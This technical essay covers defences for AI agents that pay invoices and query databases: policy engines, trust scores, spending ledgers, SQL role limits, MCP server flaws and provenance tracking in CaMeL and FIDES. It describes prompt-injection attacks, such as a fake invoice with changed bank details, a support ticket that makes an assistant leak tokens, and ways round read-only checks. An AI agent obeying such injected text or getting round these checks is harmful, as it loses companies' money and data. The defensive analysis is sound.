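AgentCap's policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not already isolated the agent for suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool is in the company's catalogue.
3. Every protected argument has support from a trusted source.
4. The policy allows this tool for the purpose the model has declared.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
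6. The agent already holds valid tokens, from the same session, for any steps that must come first.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out.

The declared purpose is a weak check, because the model writes it and a misled model can declare "pay a bill" as easily as any other purpose. Suresh and Gao acknowledge this and use the purpose to prevent a token issued for one job from being used for another.

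The token has 13 fields. Six identify the permission: the token's number, the agent, the action, the resource, the declared purpose and the session. Four record the trust score, the time of issue, the expiry time and the number of calls allowed. The other three hold the required earlier steps, the groups used to detect forbidden combinations, and a reference to the audit record. The gateway checks the signature, whether the token has expired or been withdrawn, how many calls remain, and whether the agent, action and resource match the call.

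None of these fields holds the payee or the amount. The policy engine checks the payee before it issues the token, but the design then relies on the wrapper to forward the same arguments the engine approved. A bank that receives detailed payment information in an OAuth token can itself check that the request matches what was approved.

Suresh and Gao's banking policy has a rule for a tool named send_money, which does the same job as send_payment in the invoice example:

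| Part of the rule | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Action and resource | Write, bank transfers | The token works only for making transfers |
| Intent | pay_bill or send_payment | The model must declare one of these purposes |
| Trust | At least 0.8 | An agent with a lower score gets no token |
| Requires | get_balance | The agent must hold a valid token for checking the balance |
| Lifetime | 30 seconds | The gateway refuses the token after that |
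| Budget | 1 | The token allows one call |
| Exclusion group | financial_write | The engine can forbid it in combination with other groups |
| Protected arguments | recipient | The payee needs support from a trusted source |

To use this rule, the company would label the invoice text as untrusted, and the clerk's request and the account numbers in its supplier table as trusted. While the agent works, AgentCap records the values that each source supplies.

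Suppose the agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier, checks the balance and then asks to send 4,200 euros to the new account. The tool is in the catalogue, the purpose is acceptable and the agent has a valid balance token. But the new account number appears only in the invoice, so the engine refuses the request at the third condition, without needing to recognise the notice as a fraud. If the agent had asked to pay the account on file, the supplier table would have supported that number, and the engine would have issued a token.

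The rule has gaps, though. If the clerk had pasted the whole invoice into his request, the new account number would have been part of the trusted text. The amount is not a protected argument, so a false invoice for 42,000 euros from a real supplier would pass. The balance requirement wouldn't stop it, because the rule only requires a token for checking the balance and never compares the balance with the payment.

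AgentCap also keeps a trust score *t* between 0 and 1 for each agent. It starts at 0.8 and changes after each outcome:

```
normal outcome:   new t = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)
anomaly:          new t = t × (1 − 0.3)
```

A refused call counts as an anomaly, and so does a completed call that the company's software labels anomalous. Three anomalies in a row reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. After the second, AgentCap cancels the agent's permissions to change anything, and after the third it cancels all permissions and isolates the agent. This is meant to cut off an agent that keeps testing the rules before it finds a gap in them.

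With the published numbers, refusing the invoice payment lowers the agent's score to about 0.56, below the 0.8 that the payment rule requires. Even if the agent then realises its mistake and tries the account on file, the engine will refuse that payment too. By the same formula, the agent would need almost 80 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8. Anyone who can email a false invoice could therefore stop the agent from paying real ones. A company that notices the problem can choose a lower threshold or a smaller penalty.

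### Rules that fit the task

AgentCap applies the same payment rule to every task, so it does little to prevent overreach. An agent can pay the supplier's two older, disputed invoices without breaking the rule, because it uses the account on file, declares that it is paying a bill, and can ask for a new token each time. The rules can block those payments only if they reflect what the clerk asked for. Nobody can write new rules by hand for every request, so three other systems give part of that work to a model. They differ in what the model reads and in what it can change.

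In Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, a model drafts rules from the user's request before the agent starts. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates to the rules. A solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, then looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If no such call exists, the update adds no permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the update needs approval.

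This prevents an injected instruction from quietly adding a new tool. If the clerk had asked only for a summary of the invoice, a proposal to allow send_payment would be an expansion, and the approver could refuse it. But the solver doesn't determine whether a rule is right. In the invoice case, the clerk asks for a payment without giving an account number, so the model might begin with a rule that covers any account:

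```
before:  allow send_payment when amount = 4200
after:   allow send_payment when amount = 4200
         and recipient = the new account on the invoice
```

The second version allows fewer calls than the first, so it counts as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without asking anyone. The fraudulent payment would then comply with the policy. If the model had left send_payment out of the first draft, adding it would have been an expansion, and a person could have looked at the account number. The protection therefore depends on how tightly the model drafts the first rules. Progent also lets a company add its own fixed rules, and the model cannot permit a call that those rules forbid. A company could use them to forbid payments to accounts outside the supplier table.

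*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a separate model, the planner, to draft the rules. The planner reads only the user's request and tool descriptions that the company has reviewed. It never reads a tool's own description, which may come from a third party and contain an injection. For each permission, the planner sets the number of uses and where each argument may come from. A sensitive argument must exactly match a value in the request or in a trusted record that the system fixed before the task began. A derived argument must come from a named field in the output of a named tool. Other arguments are unrestricted. Before each call runs, ordinary code checks it against these rules and reserves one use of the permission.

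ToolFence handles overreach better than AgentCap's standing rule. A request to pay one invoice permits one use of send_money, so the agent can't go on to pay the two older ones. In the fraud case, the result depends on which source the planner chooses for the payee. If the planner requires the payee to come from query_suppliers, the new account fails the check. But in an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, which makes the bill the approved source. ToolFence would then refuse an account number from another message but accept one that an attacker had put in the bill.

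A planner that has read only the request may also leave out a step the task turns out to need. ToolFence then refers the missing permission to another isolated model, which can grant it for that task. Tool output cannot grant permission directly, but the agent's new authority now depends on a model's judgement, which the fixed rules were meant to avoid.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits the model's role further. While the agent works, a model only answers preset multiple-choice questions, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source. Software fills in the facts that need no interpretation, such as whether a tool sends anything outside the company. Fixed rules then allow or refuse the call. Before deployment, a model helps write those rules, but a solver searches for any combination of facts that the rules would allow and a stated safety requirement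 forbids, and administrators review the result.

For the invoice, the requirement could be that no payment goes to an account whose number came from an untrusted source. The solver can prove that the rules meet this requirement in every case they can describe, but it can't prevent the model from recording the wrong source. If the model wrongly records that the new account number came from the supplier table, the rules will allow the payment even though they are working correctly. AgentCap avoids this because its software records the sources without using a model.

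### Limits that span several payments

A limit on each payment does little to limit what an agent spends over several payments. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent with a limit of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the first limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the second. A more accurate check on each purchase wouldn't help, because no single purchase shows the total.

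AgentCap can't express either limit. Its budget counts calls, and its rule language has no field for an amount of money. ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic built, has a ceiling on the amount but applies it to one call at a time.

The policy engine therefore has to keep a running total and, as with agents that share a daily limit, reserve each amount in the same step as the check, before the payment goes out. The steps could look like this:

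```
before the call, as one step that nothing can interrupt:
    if spent + reserved + amount > limit, refuse
    otherwise add the amount to reserved

after the call:
    bank confirms the payment     → move the amount from reserved to spent
    bank confirms it did not pay  → release the amount
    no answer                     → keep the amount reserved
```

If the daily limit is 5,000 euros, the first five payments of 900 euros reserve 4,500 euros of it. The sixth would bring the total to 5,400 euros, so the engine refuses it.

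Several recent systems work this way. *AESP*, a payment protocol for agents (2026), checks the amount against every limit that applies and reserves it in the same step. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check, which can reject a call that is plainly too large but reserves nothing. When a call's outcome is unclear, Agent libOS charges the maximum, while ToolFence keeps the use reserved until someone establishes what happened. These choices will sometimes block a legitimate payment, but releasing the money too early could let the agent pay twice.

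The same method works for a budget for the agent's own running costs. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets and describes reserving a high estimate before each request to a model, then refunding the unused part. Payments are easier in one respect, because the amount is usually known in advance.

Agents that work in parallel need to be checked against a common total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that accepts at most $250,000 of exposure in a day. On a normal day they stay well below that limit. But if one event prompts them all to buy at once, checking each agent separately lets their combined orders exceed it, reaching 2.4 times the permitted amount in the paper's example. A shared ledger blocks any order that would break the limit.

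*Global Coherence* (2026) offers the alternative of dividing the budget beforehand. Five agents could each receive 1,000 euros of a 5,000 euro limit and check their own spending without consulting the others, but one agent may run out while another has money left. For payments to suppliers, a shared ledger seems better, since invoices vary in size and a bank transfer is slow enough that one more database lookup hardly matters.

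Payment standards are starting to include some of these controls. According to *ActWithin* (2026), the version of AP2 that Google had documented by 20 November 2026 lets a user's signed instruction include cumulative budgets and a maximum number of payments. It also restricts agents from creating overlapping payment instructions while an earlier one is unresolved.

Payments can add up to the correct total and still be wrong. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) compares an instruction to make one payment of ten units of a digital currency with a spending allowance of ten units. The allowance also permits two payments of five. Both stay within the limit and the total is correct, but the user authorised neither. A company that wants to pay one invoice once needs to fix the amount, limit the number of payments and cap the total.

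A check can also fail because it runs too early. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that must refer any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The software finds $210,000 in one document and passes the customer. A later document adds $75,000, but the software doesn't repeat the check. A payment rule can fail in the same way if the engine approves an amount and another program then adds a fee or combines several invoices. The check has to cover the final values that the bank will receive.

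### Who writes the rules, and what they miss

All of these systems reliably enforce their rules, so how useful they are depends on how good the rules are. Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's list of user tasks, and they did not change the policies once testing began. That is a fair way to run a test, but a company has no complete list of what its employees will ask for. When Zhang and colleagues applied ActGov's rules to a benchmark they had not been written for, the rules blocked every attack but also most of the legitimate work.

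Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others succeeded because the rule writers had left an argument unprotected or hadn't labelled the field carrying the false value as untrusted. Suresh and Gao describe these oversights as gaps in the policy, since the software enforced the rules it had, but the company would lose the money either way. The payment rule in their own example leaves the amount unprotected.

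Rules can also be too strict by accident. AgentCap includes an analyser that compares every pair of permissions in a policy before deployment. In a customer-service policy with only eight permissions, it found that no agent could get the permission to delete a customer, because the rule on which permissions an agent must already hold conflicted with the rule on which ones it may not hold together. Suresh and Gao found and corrected a similar fault in their banking policy, which has 11 permissions. Researchers made this kind of mistake in policies that fit on a page or two, so a company with hundreds of tools will probably make it often.

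An analyser can find such conflicts because they follow from the rules alone. It can't detect that a supplier shouldn't be on the list, or that 1,000 euros is too high a limit. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the tools that check their policy language, and they leave a person responsible for choosing the right limits. In their design, the owner of the data source sets the upper limit on what an agent may do. The team that builds the agent can tighten this limit but not loosen it.

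*AESP* lets an agent act if any one of its policies permits the action. A company that adds a generous policy for emergencies therefore also raises the limit on ordinary days, unless it restricts when the emergency policy applies. AESP requires a person to authorise changes that widen permissions, but this helps only if that person understands how the policies combine.

Mellafe Zuvic takes the strictest position on who may write the rules, arguing that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if the model wrote it before deployment. Otherwise, an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule used to check it. In ScopeGate, which follows this principle, a person lists the permitted tools, the accepted values for sensitive arguments and the maximum amount. Calls that can change something may also need an identifier that prevents repeats,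 which trusted software must supply. ScopeGate refuses any call that doesn't meet these requirements.

By this standard, Progent, ToolFence and ActGov fail, since a model helps to write the rules in each of them. The objection is strongest against Progent, whose model reads tool output while it revises the policy. It is weaker against ToolFence's initial plan, because the planner reads nothing an attacker should be able to control, and against ActGov, whose administrators review the rules first. A planner can still misinterpret an honest request. Shi and colleagues would reply that nobody can write rules by hand for every task, and for a general office assistant they are probably right. Accounts payable is a narrower job, with a known set of payees and an existing procedure for adding new ones. A company can therefore follow Mellafe Zuvic's rule there for the payee and the maximum amount,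 and use a model's draft only to restrict the agent further.

His rule is harder to follow than it looks because it also covers the lists. The approved list in his test contained a single account. A real company would take its list from the supplier table, which another agent may update from suppliers' emails. An attacker could send the change of bank details to that agent. The payment agent would then find the new account in a trusted source, and every check on the payment would pass. The company has to protect changes to the table at least as carefully as the payments that rely on it.

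Kurady and colleagues describe a slower way for a rule to lose its effect. An insurer requires a senior review of any application with three or more problems. The software finds four. One step corrects an address, another removes a duplicate claim and a third dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. Each step stays within its instructions, but only one problem remains when the rule runs, and nobody reviews the application. A company that sends suspicious invoices to a person could lose that review in the same way if its agents are allowed to clear the warning signs. Kurady and colleagues propose recalculating the number of problems from the original records.

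The software that enforces the rules can have bugs too, so a fixed rule is only as dependable as its code. An early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was NaN, a special value that means "not a number". The code checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling, and that comparison is always false for NaN. *Concordat* (2026), a system in which an agent can give part of its budget to another, once accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative sum. The developers of both systems fixed these errors, which are easier to find and repair than a model's occasional bad judgement.

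Checks on calls also work best when the arguments have a clear meaning. A rule for send_payment can refer to the recipient because the tool has a field for it. A tool that runs any database command the agent writes may take only one argument, a string of text. Two commands can look almost the same even though one changes a single supplier's row and the other changes every supplier's row. Zhou and Zhang note that these checks depend on accurately understanding what each tool does, and for a general database tool much of that information is in the database itself.

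## The case for validation at the database and the API

A database can tell those two commands apart because it has to work out which rows a command affects in order to run it. This is one reason many engineers would put the limits in the system that holds the data or the money. They want that system to reject a bad request whoever sends it, whether an employee, an overnight program or an agent. A company may change its model several times a year, and a stranger's email might mislead any of those models, but every payment still has to go through the same payment system.

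Many company systems don't work this way yet. The clerk in the invoice example may pay suppliers through a form that offers only approved accounts. The API behind the form may accept any account, because its designers assumed that requests would come from the form. An agent that calls the API directly bypasses the restriction. A 2026 column in SC Media, a security publication, describes the same gap in trading systems, where the user interface may suggest an order limit that the server doesn't enforce. The column also describes an agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking through an API that didn't check whose booking it was.

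### Free SQL or fixed queries

Programs read and change most company databases with SQL, a language of text commands. A developer can give an agent a tool that runs any SQL the model writes, or only a set of queries that an engineer wrote beforehand. A fixed query for looking up a supplier could be:

```
SELECT name, iban FROM suppliers WHERE supplier_id = $1
```

The model supplies only the value for $1, the supplier's number. The database interprets the query before it inserts the value, so a value that contains SQL cannot become a command. This kind of query, called a parameterised query, is the standard defence against SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands where a program expects data and the program runs them. With this tool, a misled agent could look up the wrong supplier, but it couldn't change an account number or read the payroll.

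Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a product that deliberately does not accept SQL written by a model. The model instead calls one of seven fixed tools, for example to read records or update one, and ordinary software turns each call into SQL. Microsoft is concerned about mistakes as much as attacks, because models are most likely to make subtle errors in complex queries, which are the ones users most want help with. A company can also switch off the general tools and offer only stored procedures, which are routines kept in the database. One procedure could record a payment and mark the invoice as paid in a single step, which is what Clark and Wilson meant by a well-formed transaction.

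Fixed tools still need sensible permissions. The simplified setup example in Microsoft's announcement gives anonymous users every permission on a customer table. Bytebase, which sells a competing product, praises Google's database toolbox for letting agents run only reviewed queries. But it warns that the toolbox's ready-made tool for running any SQL may have no read-only mode, row limit or timeout. A developer who adds that tool loses the benefit of the reviewed queries.

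The main drawback of fixed queries is that they only answer questions someone anticipated. A manager who asks which suppliers have raised their prices by more than 10% since their last contract probably needs a query nobody has written. A company can list in advance the queries needed to pay invoices, so it has little reason to let an agent write its own SQL for that task. Analysts' questions are harder to anticipate, so their agents need other limits.

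### Limits on free SQL

Companies often want free SQL to be read-only, and some tools enforce this by checking that the text begins with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading data. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, this query passes that check:

```
SELECT nextval('invoice_number');
```

The query returns the next invoice number, but it also moves the counter forward, so the company's next invoice will skip a number. A skipped number is only a nuisance, but a SELECT can call any function the database account may use, and some functions read files on the server or disconnect other users. The query text could also continue with a semicolon and a second command that changes data.

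NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, records an MCP database package that failed to enforce its read-only mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an advisory on the same flaw, recommends refusing chains of commands and giving the server a database account with narrow permissions. A more complete set of controls has six layers:

1. **Parse the text.** A parser turns the SQL into a tree of its parts, such as commands, tables, columns and functions. Later checks can then examine what the query does instead of how its text begins.
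2. **Allow one read-only statement.** The software refuses text that contains two statements, and also a query that hides a change inside a subordinate part.
3. **Restrict tables, columns and functions.** A short list of permitted functions would leave out nextval, for example.
4. **Cap rows and running time.** Without these caps, one query could copy the whole customer table into the model's context or slow down the database for everyone.
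5. **Use a read-only database role.** A role is a database account with its own permissions. The database checks every statement against them, so it refuses a change that the earlier layers missed.
6. **Apply row-level security.** The database adds a condition to each query, so that users get only the rows they are allowed to see.

Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, recommends setting up the role first, because a parser with a bug still passes the bad query to the database, whereas a role without permission to write cannot write whatever SQL arrives. He sells a hosted service with similar controls, but the reasoning holds without it. In PostgreSQL, an engineer could set up the last two layers and the time limit like this:

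```
CREATE ROLE invoice_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (supplier_id, name) ON suppliers TO invoice_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON invoices TO invoice_reader;
ALTER ROLE invoice_reader SET statement_timeout = '5s';

ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_department ON invoices FOR SELECT TO invoice_reader
  USING (department = current_setting('app.department'));
```

This role can read two columns of the supplier table and the whole invoice table, but it can't change either table. It has no permission on the invoice counter, so PostgreSQL rejects the sample query too. The five-second limit is weaker because it is a default that a command in the same session can change.

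The policy in the last two lines limits the role to one department's invoices, even if the model's query covers all of them. Before each query, trusted software sets app.department from the user's login. If the model supplied the department, an injected instruction could change it. Vivek adds that the setting should expire at the end of each transaction. Servers often reuse one connection for several users, so a leftover setting could expose the wrong department's invoices to the next user.

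If the agent can write its own SQL, the setting needs further protection, because a PostgreSQL function can change it from inside a SELECT. The parser has to block that function. Alternatively, the company can give each department its own database role and base the policy on the role, since a query can't switch to another role without permission.

### What researchers found in database agents

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) were the first to study these attacks closely, in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a job-board chatbot with LangChain and GPT-3.5 and gave it full permissions on the database. By default, it ran whatever a user asked for, including a request to delete a table. They then added instructions to the prompt that forbade changes to the database and restricted what users could read. Attackers got past each restriction in all 30 attempts. In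 another test, text planted in a job posting led the chatbot to change one user's email address when another user asked an ordinary question about jobs.

Most of the attacks also worked on the other models that could run the chatbot reliably, although attacking GPT-4 took more elaborate prompts. These models are now old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the findings on defences are still more relevant. A read-only role stopped the changes but still let users read other people's records. To prevent that, Pedro and colleagues rewrote each query to cover only the current user's rows, much as row-level security does. They also had a second model check query results for injected instructions, but considered this a partial defence because an attacker might mislead that model too.

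In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on the MCP server of Supabase, a database provider (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). In the demonstration, a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which comes from an attacker. Instructions in that ticket lead the assistant to copy a private table of access tokens into the ticket, where the attacker can read them. The database had row-level security, but the assistant connected through an account that was exempt from it.

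Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reported such a leak and that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. The two descriptions are compatible because row-level security worked but did not apply to the account the agent used. As Willison notes, read-only mode would have stopped the assistant from writing the tokens into the ticket, though not from reading them. Supabase had added warnings to query results telling the model to ignore commands inside them, and found that this reduced the risk without eliminating it. It now advises companies to keep agents away from production data. A company that can't do this could connect the agent through an account that is subject to row-level security and has no access to the token table.

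Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a different fault in Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL. The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL blocks changes to data. But it accepted several commands in one string, so the first could end the transaction and the next could change data. The fix was to use prepared statements, which accept only one command at a time, and to close the connection after each call.

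Datadog Security Labs also recommended a role with few permissions, but found that a command run under that role could still change the settings of a shared connection, for example by setting a time limit so short that other users' queries failed. Closing the connection after each call prevents this.

The repair reached users slowly. The server first appeared in November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Anthropic fixed the source code and archived the project in May 2025, but the published version still had the flaw in August, when people were downloading it about 21,000 times a week. Limiting the agent's database role would have given a company some protection during those months.

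Similar mistakes continued into 2026. Researchers at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and described serious flaws in three. The server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, checked only that a query began with SELECT, and anyone who could reach it over the network could use it without logging in. The server for Apache Doris, another analytics database, had a more elaborate validator, but it checked only the first part of the query. The server also added an unchecked database name to the start of the text, so an attacker could put commands there. Pinot's developers added an optional login, which Akamai considers only a partial fix, and Apache patched the Doris server. The third server, from Alibaba, gave out information about database tables without requiring a login, and Alibaba chose not to change it.

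In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed two flaws in its MCP server for PostgreSQL. According to *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the server's list of forbidden SQL was incomplete, so an agent in read-only mode could still change data. *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a command that passed the read-only check and could run programs on the database's machine, though only if the agent's role had permission to do so. AWS fixed both flaws, and in both notices it calls a role with minimal permissions the strongest control.

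Checking the parsed query is better than using a list of forbidden words, but it can also have gaps. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* describes a server that checked function names but missed those in the FROM clause, the part of a query that usually names its tables. An attacker could use this gap to read files. Vivek reports that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL servers in 2026, mostly through similar mistakes. A parser-based check has to cover all of PostgreSQL's many commands and functions, whereas a database role starts with few permissions and the company adds only those the agent needs.

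### How common the flaws are

Surveys of MCP servers give a rough idea of how common such problems are. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers on the public internet in July and found 68 vulnerabilities, including SQL injection. He also found that 91.8 per cent of the servers had no OAuth login, but some of these may not have exposed private data, because they used another kind of login or offered only public information. Padilla worked alone with a tool he had built, and 49 of the 68 vulnerabilities were not yet public when he wrote, so other researchers could not fully check his results.

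Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry. The scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 11.14 per cent of them, and a manual check of a sample of the findings lowered the estimate to about 7.6 per cent. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2 per cent of 1,899 servers. Kraishan and Hasan's team counted different things, so the similar percentages don't show that the rate has stayed the same.

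Kraishan found that, of the servers with more than one version, 40.6 per cent had silently changed what they offered, and 4.2 per cent had moved to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. A company can't assume that an outside server will stay the same after one review, but it has more control over the permissions in its own database.

### Checking what a payment means

An API can check a request's form against a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may hold. For send_payment, the schema might require a valid account number, a positive whole number of cents and a known currency. Like other input validation, this check would accept the payment to the attacker's account and a payment of 4,200 cents that should have been 4,200 euros, because both requests have the right form.

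To catch these errors, the software has to compare the request with the company's records. The bank doesn't have those records, so the company would need a payment service of its own between the agent and the bank. The service would hold the bank credential and run four checks before each payment:

| Question | What the service compares | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Is the payee in the supplier register? | The account number with the supplier's entry | Paying the new account on the fraudulent notice |
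| Does the amount match the invoice? | The amount and currency with the approved invoice | Paying 42 euros instead of 4,200 |
| Should the company pay this invoice now? | The invoice's status in the ledger | Paying an invoice that is in dispute |
| Is this a retry? | The request's identifier with earlier ones | Paying the same invoice twice |

A policy engine at the agent's gateway could run the same checks, but checks in the payment service also apply to the clerk's payment form, the overnight payment run, and any agent the company connects later.

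An even simpler tool would be pay_invoice(invoice_id). The model would supply only the invoice number, and the service would look up the payee and amount. As with a parameterised query, the model would have less to get wrong. A notice of new bank details in the invoice text couldn't change the payment, because the tool would have no field for an account number.

However, the records have to be correct. If the agent also enters invoices into the ledger, it could copy a false amount from a document, and the payment would match the false entry. Many finance departments compare an invoice with the purchase order and the record of delivery before approving it. An agent that could edit all three could make false records match, so the company should divide those permissions between different agents or people.

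### How an idempotency key prevents a second payment

Engineers call the identifier that marks a retry an idempotency key, because an operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Suppose the service pays the invoice, but its reply gets lost on the way back to the agent's host program:

```
10:00:00  The service receives a request to pay invoice 1187,
          with the key "invoice-1187".
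          It stores the key and the details, then pays 4,200 euros.
10:00:30  The host program has received no reply, so it sends
          the same request again with the same key.
          The service finds the key, returns the first payment's
          number and pays nothing more.
```

The service has to store a request's idempotency key before it pays, and its database must reject duplicate keys. Otherwise, two copies of the request that arrive together could both go through. The service should also reject a request that reuses a key with a different payee or amount, because that request isn't a simple retry.

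The service can also lose contact with the bank after sending the payment, with no confirmation that it went through. It should check the outcome with the bank, or retry with a key that the bank recognises, before it reports failure to the agent.

Ordinary software should create the key from the invoice number, since a model might write a new one after a timeout. A key based on the invoice also stops an agent from splitting the retry into two payments of 2,100 euros, because the service has already stored that key with the full amount. Each genuine instalment would need its own ledger entry and key. Since services often delete old keys, the ledger should permanently record that the company has paid the invoice.

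### Old systems and permitted mistakes

These controls are easier to build into a new system than to add to an old one. In many companies, an application logs into the database with one shared account, and the application's code controls what each employee may see. Because every employee's queries come from the same account, the database can't apply row-level security to individual employees until developers change the application. Strict new rules may also block an old program that works only without them, such as a payment run that uses a supplier's former account number. A company could build the payment service for agents first and move its other software over later, but until it finishes, an agent that gains access to one of the older routes to the bank can avoid the new checks.

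A refusal can also leave the user without an answer. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most per employee. The model writes a correct query, but the database rejects it because the analyst isn't allowed to read the employee table. The data is safe, but the analyst doesn't know whether a different query would have worked.

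Fei and colleagues tested how well models handle such restrictions, using 21,502 combinations of a question and a user's role. Many models wrote forbidden queries even though the prompt included the role's permissions, sometimes after reasoning correctly about those permissions. Fei and colleagues think that the database should still enforce the permissions, and that a model can be more useful if it understands them, because it can refuse early or find a permitted query.

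Column permissions also can't prevent every disclosure. Fei and colleagues point out that a user who isn't allowed to see salaries could estimate them from hourly wages and hours worked. To prevent this, whoever writes the permissions has to consider what users can work out by combining the columns they can see.

The most basic problem is that a request can pass every check and still be wrong. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to summarise one engineering project, but whose credential can read several. The database would accept a request to read a second project, although that isn't part of the task. Similarly, if the accounts-payable agent also tries to pay two older invoices, the payments pass the checks because the supplier is in the register, the amounts match and neither payment is a retry. The service would block them only if someone had recorded the dispute in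 the ledger. Because the request contains only the invoice numbers, the service also can't check whether the agent chose those invoices because the clerk asked for them or because of a line in a supplier's email.

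## The case for tracking where data came from

Software has to record where each value came from, known as its provenance, while the agent works. Otherwise it can't tell whether the agent chose an invoice because of the clerk's request or a supplier's email. Supporters of this approach would let the agent use information from an untrusted document but not let the document determine a consequential action.

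AgentCap and ToolFence apply part of this idea by checking the source of sensitive arguments just before a call. Information-flow control is more general. It labels data when the data enters the system and updates the labels whenever the agent combines or rewrites the data.

### Two labels and a rule

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label, building on a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. An integrity label records whether data can be trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. When software combines two values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

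```
integrity(a with b) = trusted, only if a and b are both trusted
readers(a with b)   = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)
```

Suppose the agent writes a note based on a contract that finance and legal staff may read and an invoice that finance and purchasing staff may read. Only people on both lists may read the note. This group is written {finance, legal} ∩ {finance, purchasing}, and it contains only finance staff. The note is also untrusted, because the invoice came from outside the company.

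The software then checks the labels before each call:

```
allow a payment if  the decision to pay is trusted
                    and every protected argument is trusted
allow a message if  every recipient is in readers(message)
```

Software can track which inputs went into each output of an ordinary program. Nobody can reliably do this inside a language model, so Costa and colleagues give a model's output the combined label of everything the model has read. An ordinary agent that has read the invoice therefore can't make any payment, even to the right account. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

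### CaMeL and the plan written in advance

Both designs build on Willison's (2023) proposal, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to split an agent into two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-author Ilia Shumailov also worked on CaMeL, describes how CaMeL does this. A privileged model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a Python program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and answers questions about it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks the sources of every value and checks the company's policy before each tool call. According to TechSpot, if a call fails the check, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm it.

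For the invoice, the plan might be:

```
invoice  = read_invoice("latest")
name     = quarantined_model("Which supplier sent this?", invoice)
number   = quarantined_model("What is the invoice number?", invoice)
supplier = query_suppliers(name)
send_payment(recipient=supplier.account, amount=4200, reference=number)
```

The privileged model writes all five lines of the program before any software opens the invoice. Only the quarantined model reads the notice of new bank details, and it can't add any lines, so the payment goes to the account on file.

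But the privileged model could also have written a plan that has the quarantined model extract the account number from the invoice. That would be a natural mistake, since many invoices include one. The attacker's account number would then reach send_payment without any injected step. The interpreter records that the number came from the invoice, so a policy on payees can stop the payment. Without such a policy, the fraud succeeds. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without policies, so their results cover injected steps but not false values.

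The policy also needs careful wording, because a rule against any recipient that depends on the invoice would block the correct payment too. In the plan above, the supplier's name comes from the invoice and determines which account the agent retrieves. To avoid this problem, the clerk could name the supplier in his request, or the company could accept any account from the supplier table, however the agent chose the row. Under the second option, a false invoice could still direct the payment to the wrong supplier, but only to one the company has already approved.

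### FIDES and the hidden invoice

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model (the planner) chooses one tool call, waits for the result and then chooses the next. The planner's context starts with the label "trusted". When a tool returns data that would lower this label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents.

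| Step | What the planner sees | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | `#invoice` | Untrusted |
| Ask the quarantined model who sent `#invoice` | `#name` | Untrusted |
| Look up `#name` in the supplier table | `#supplier` | Untrusted, because the lookup used `#name` |
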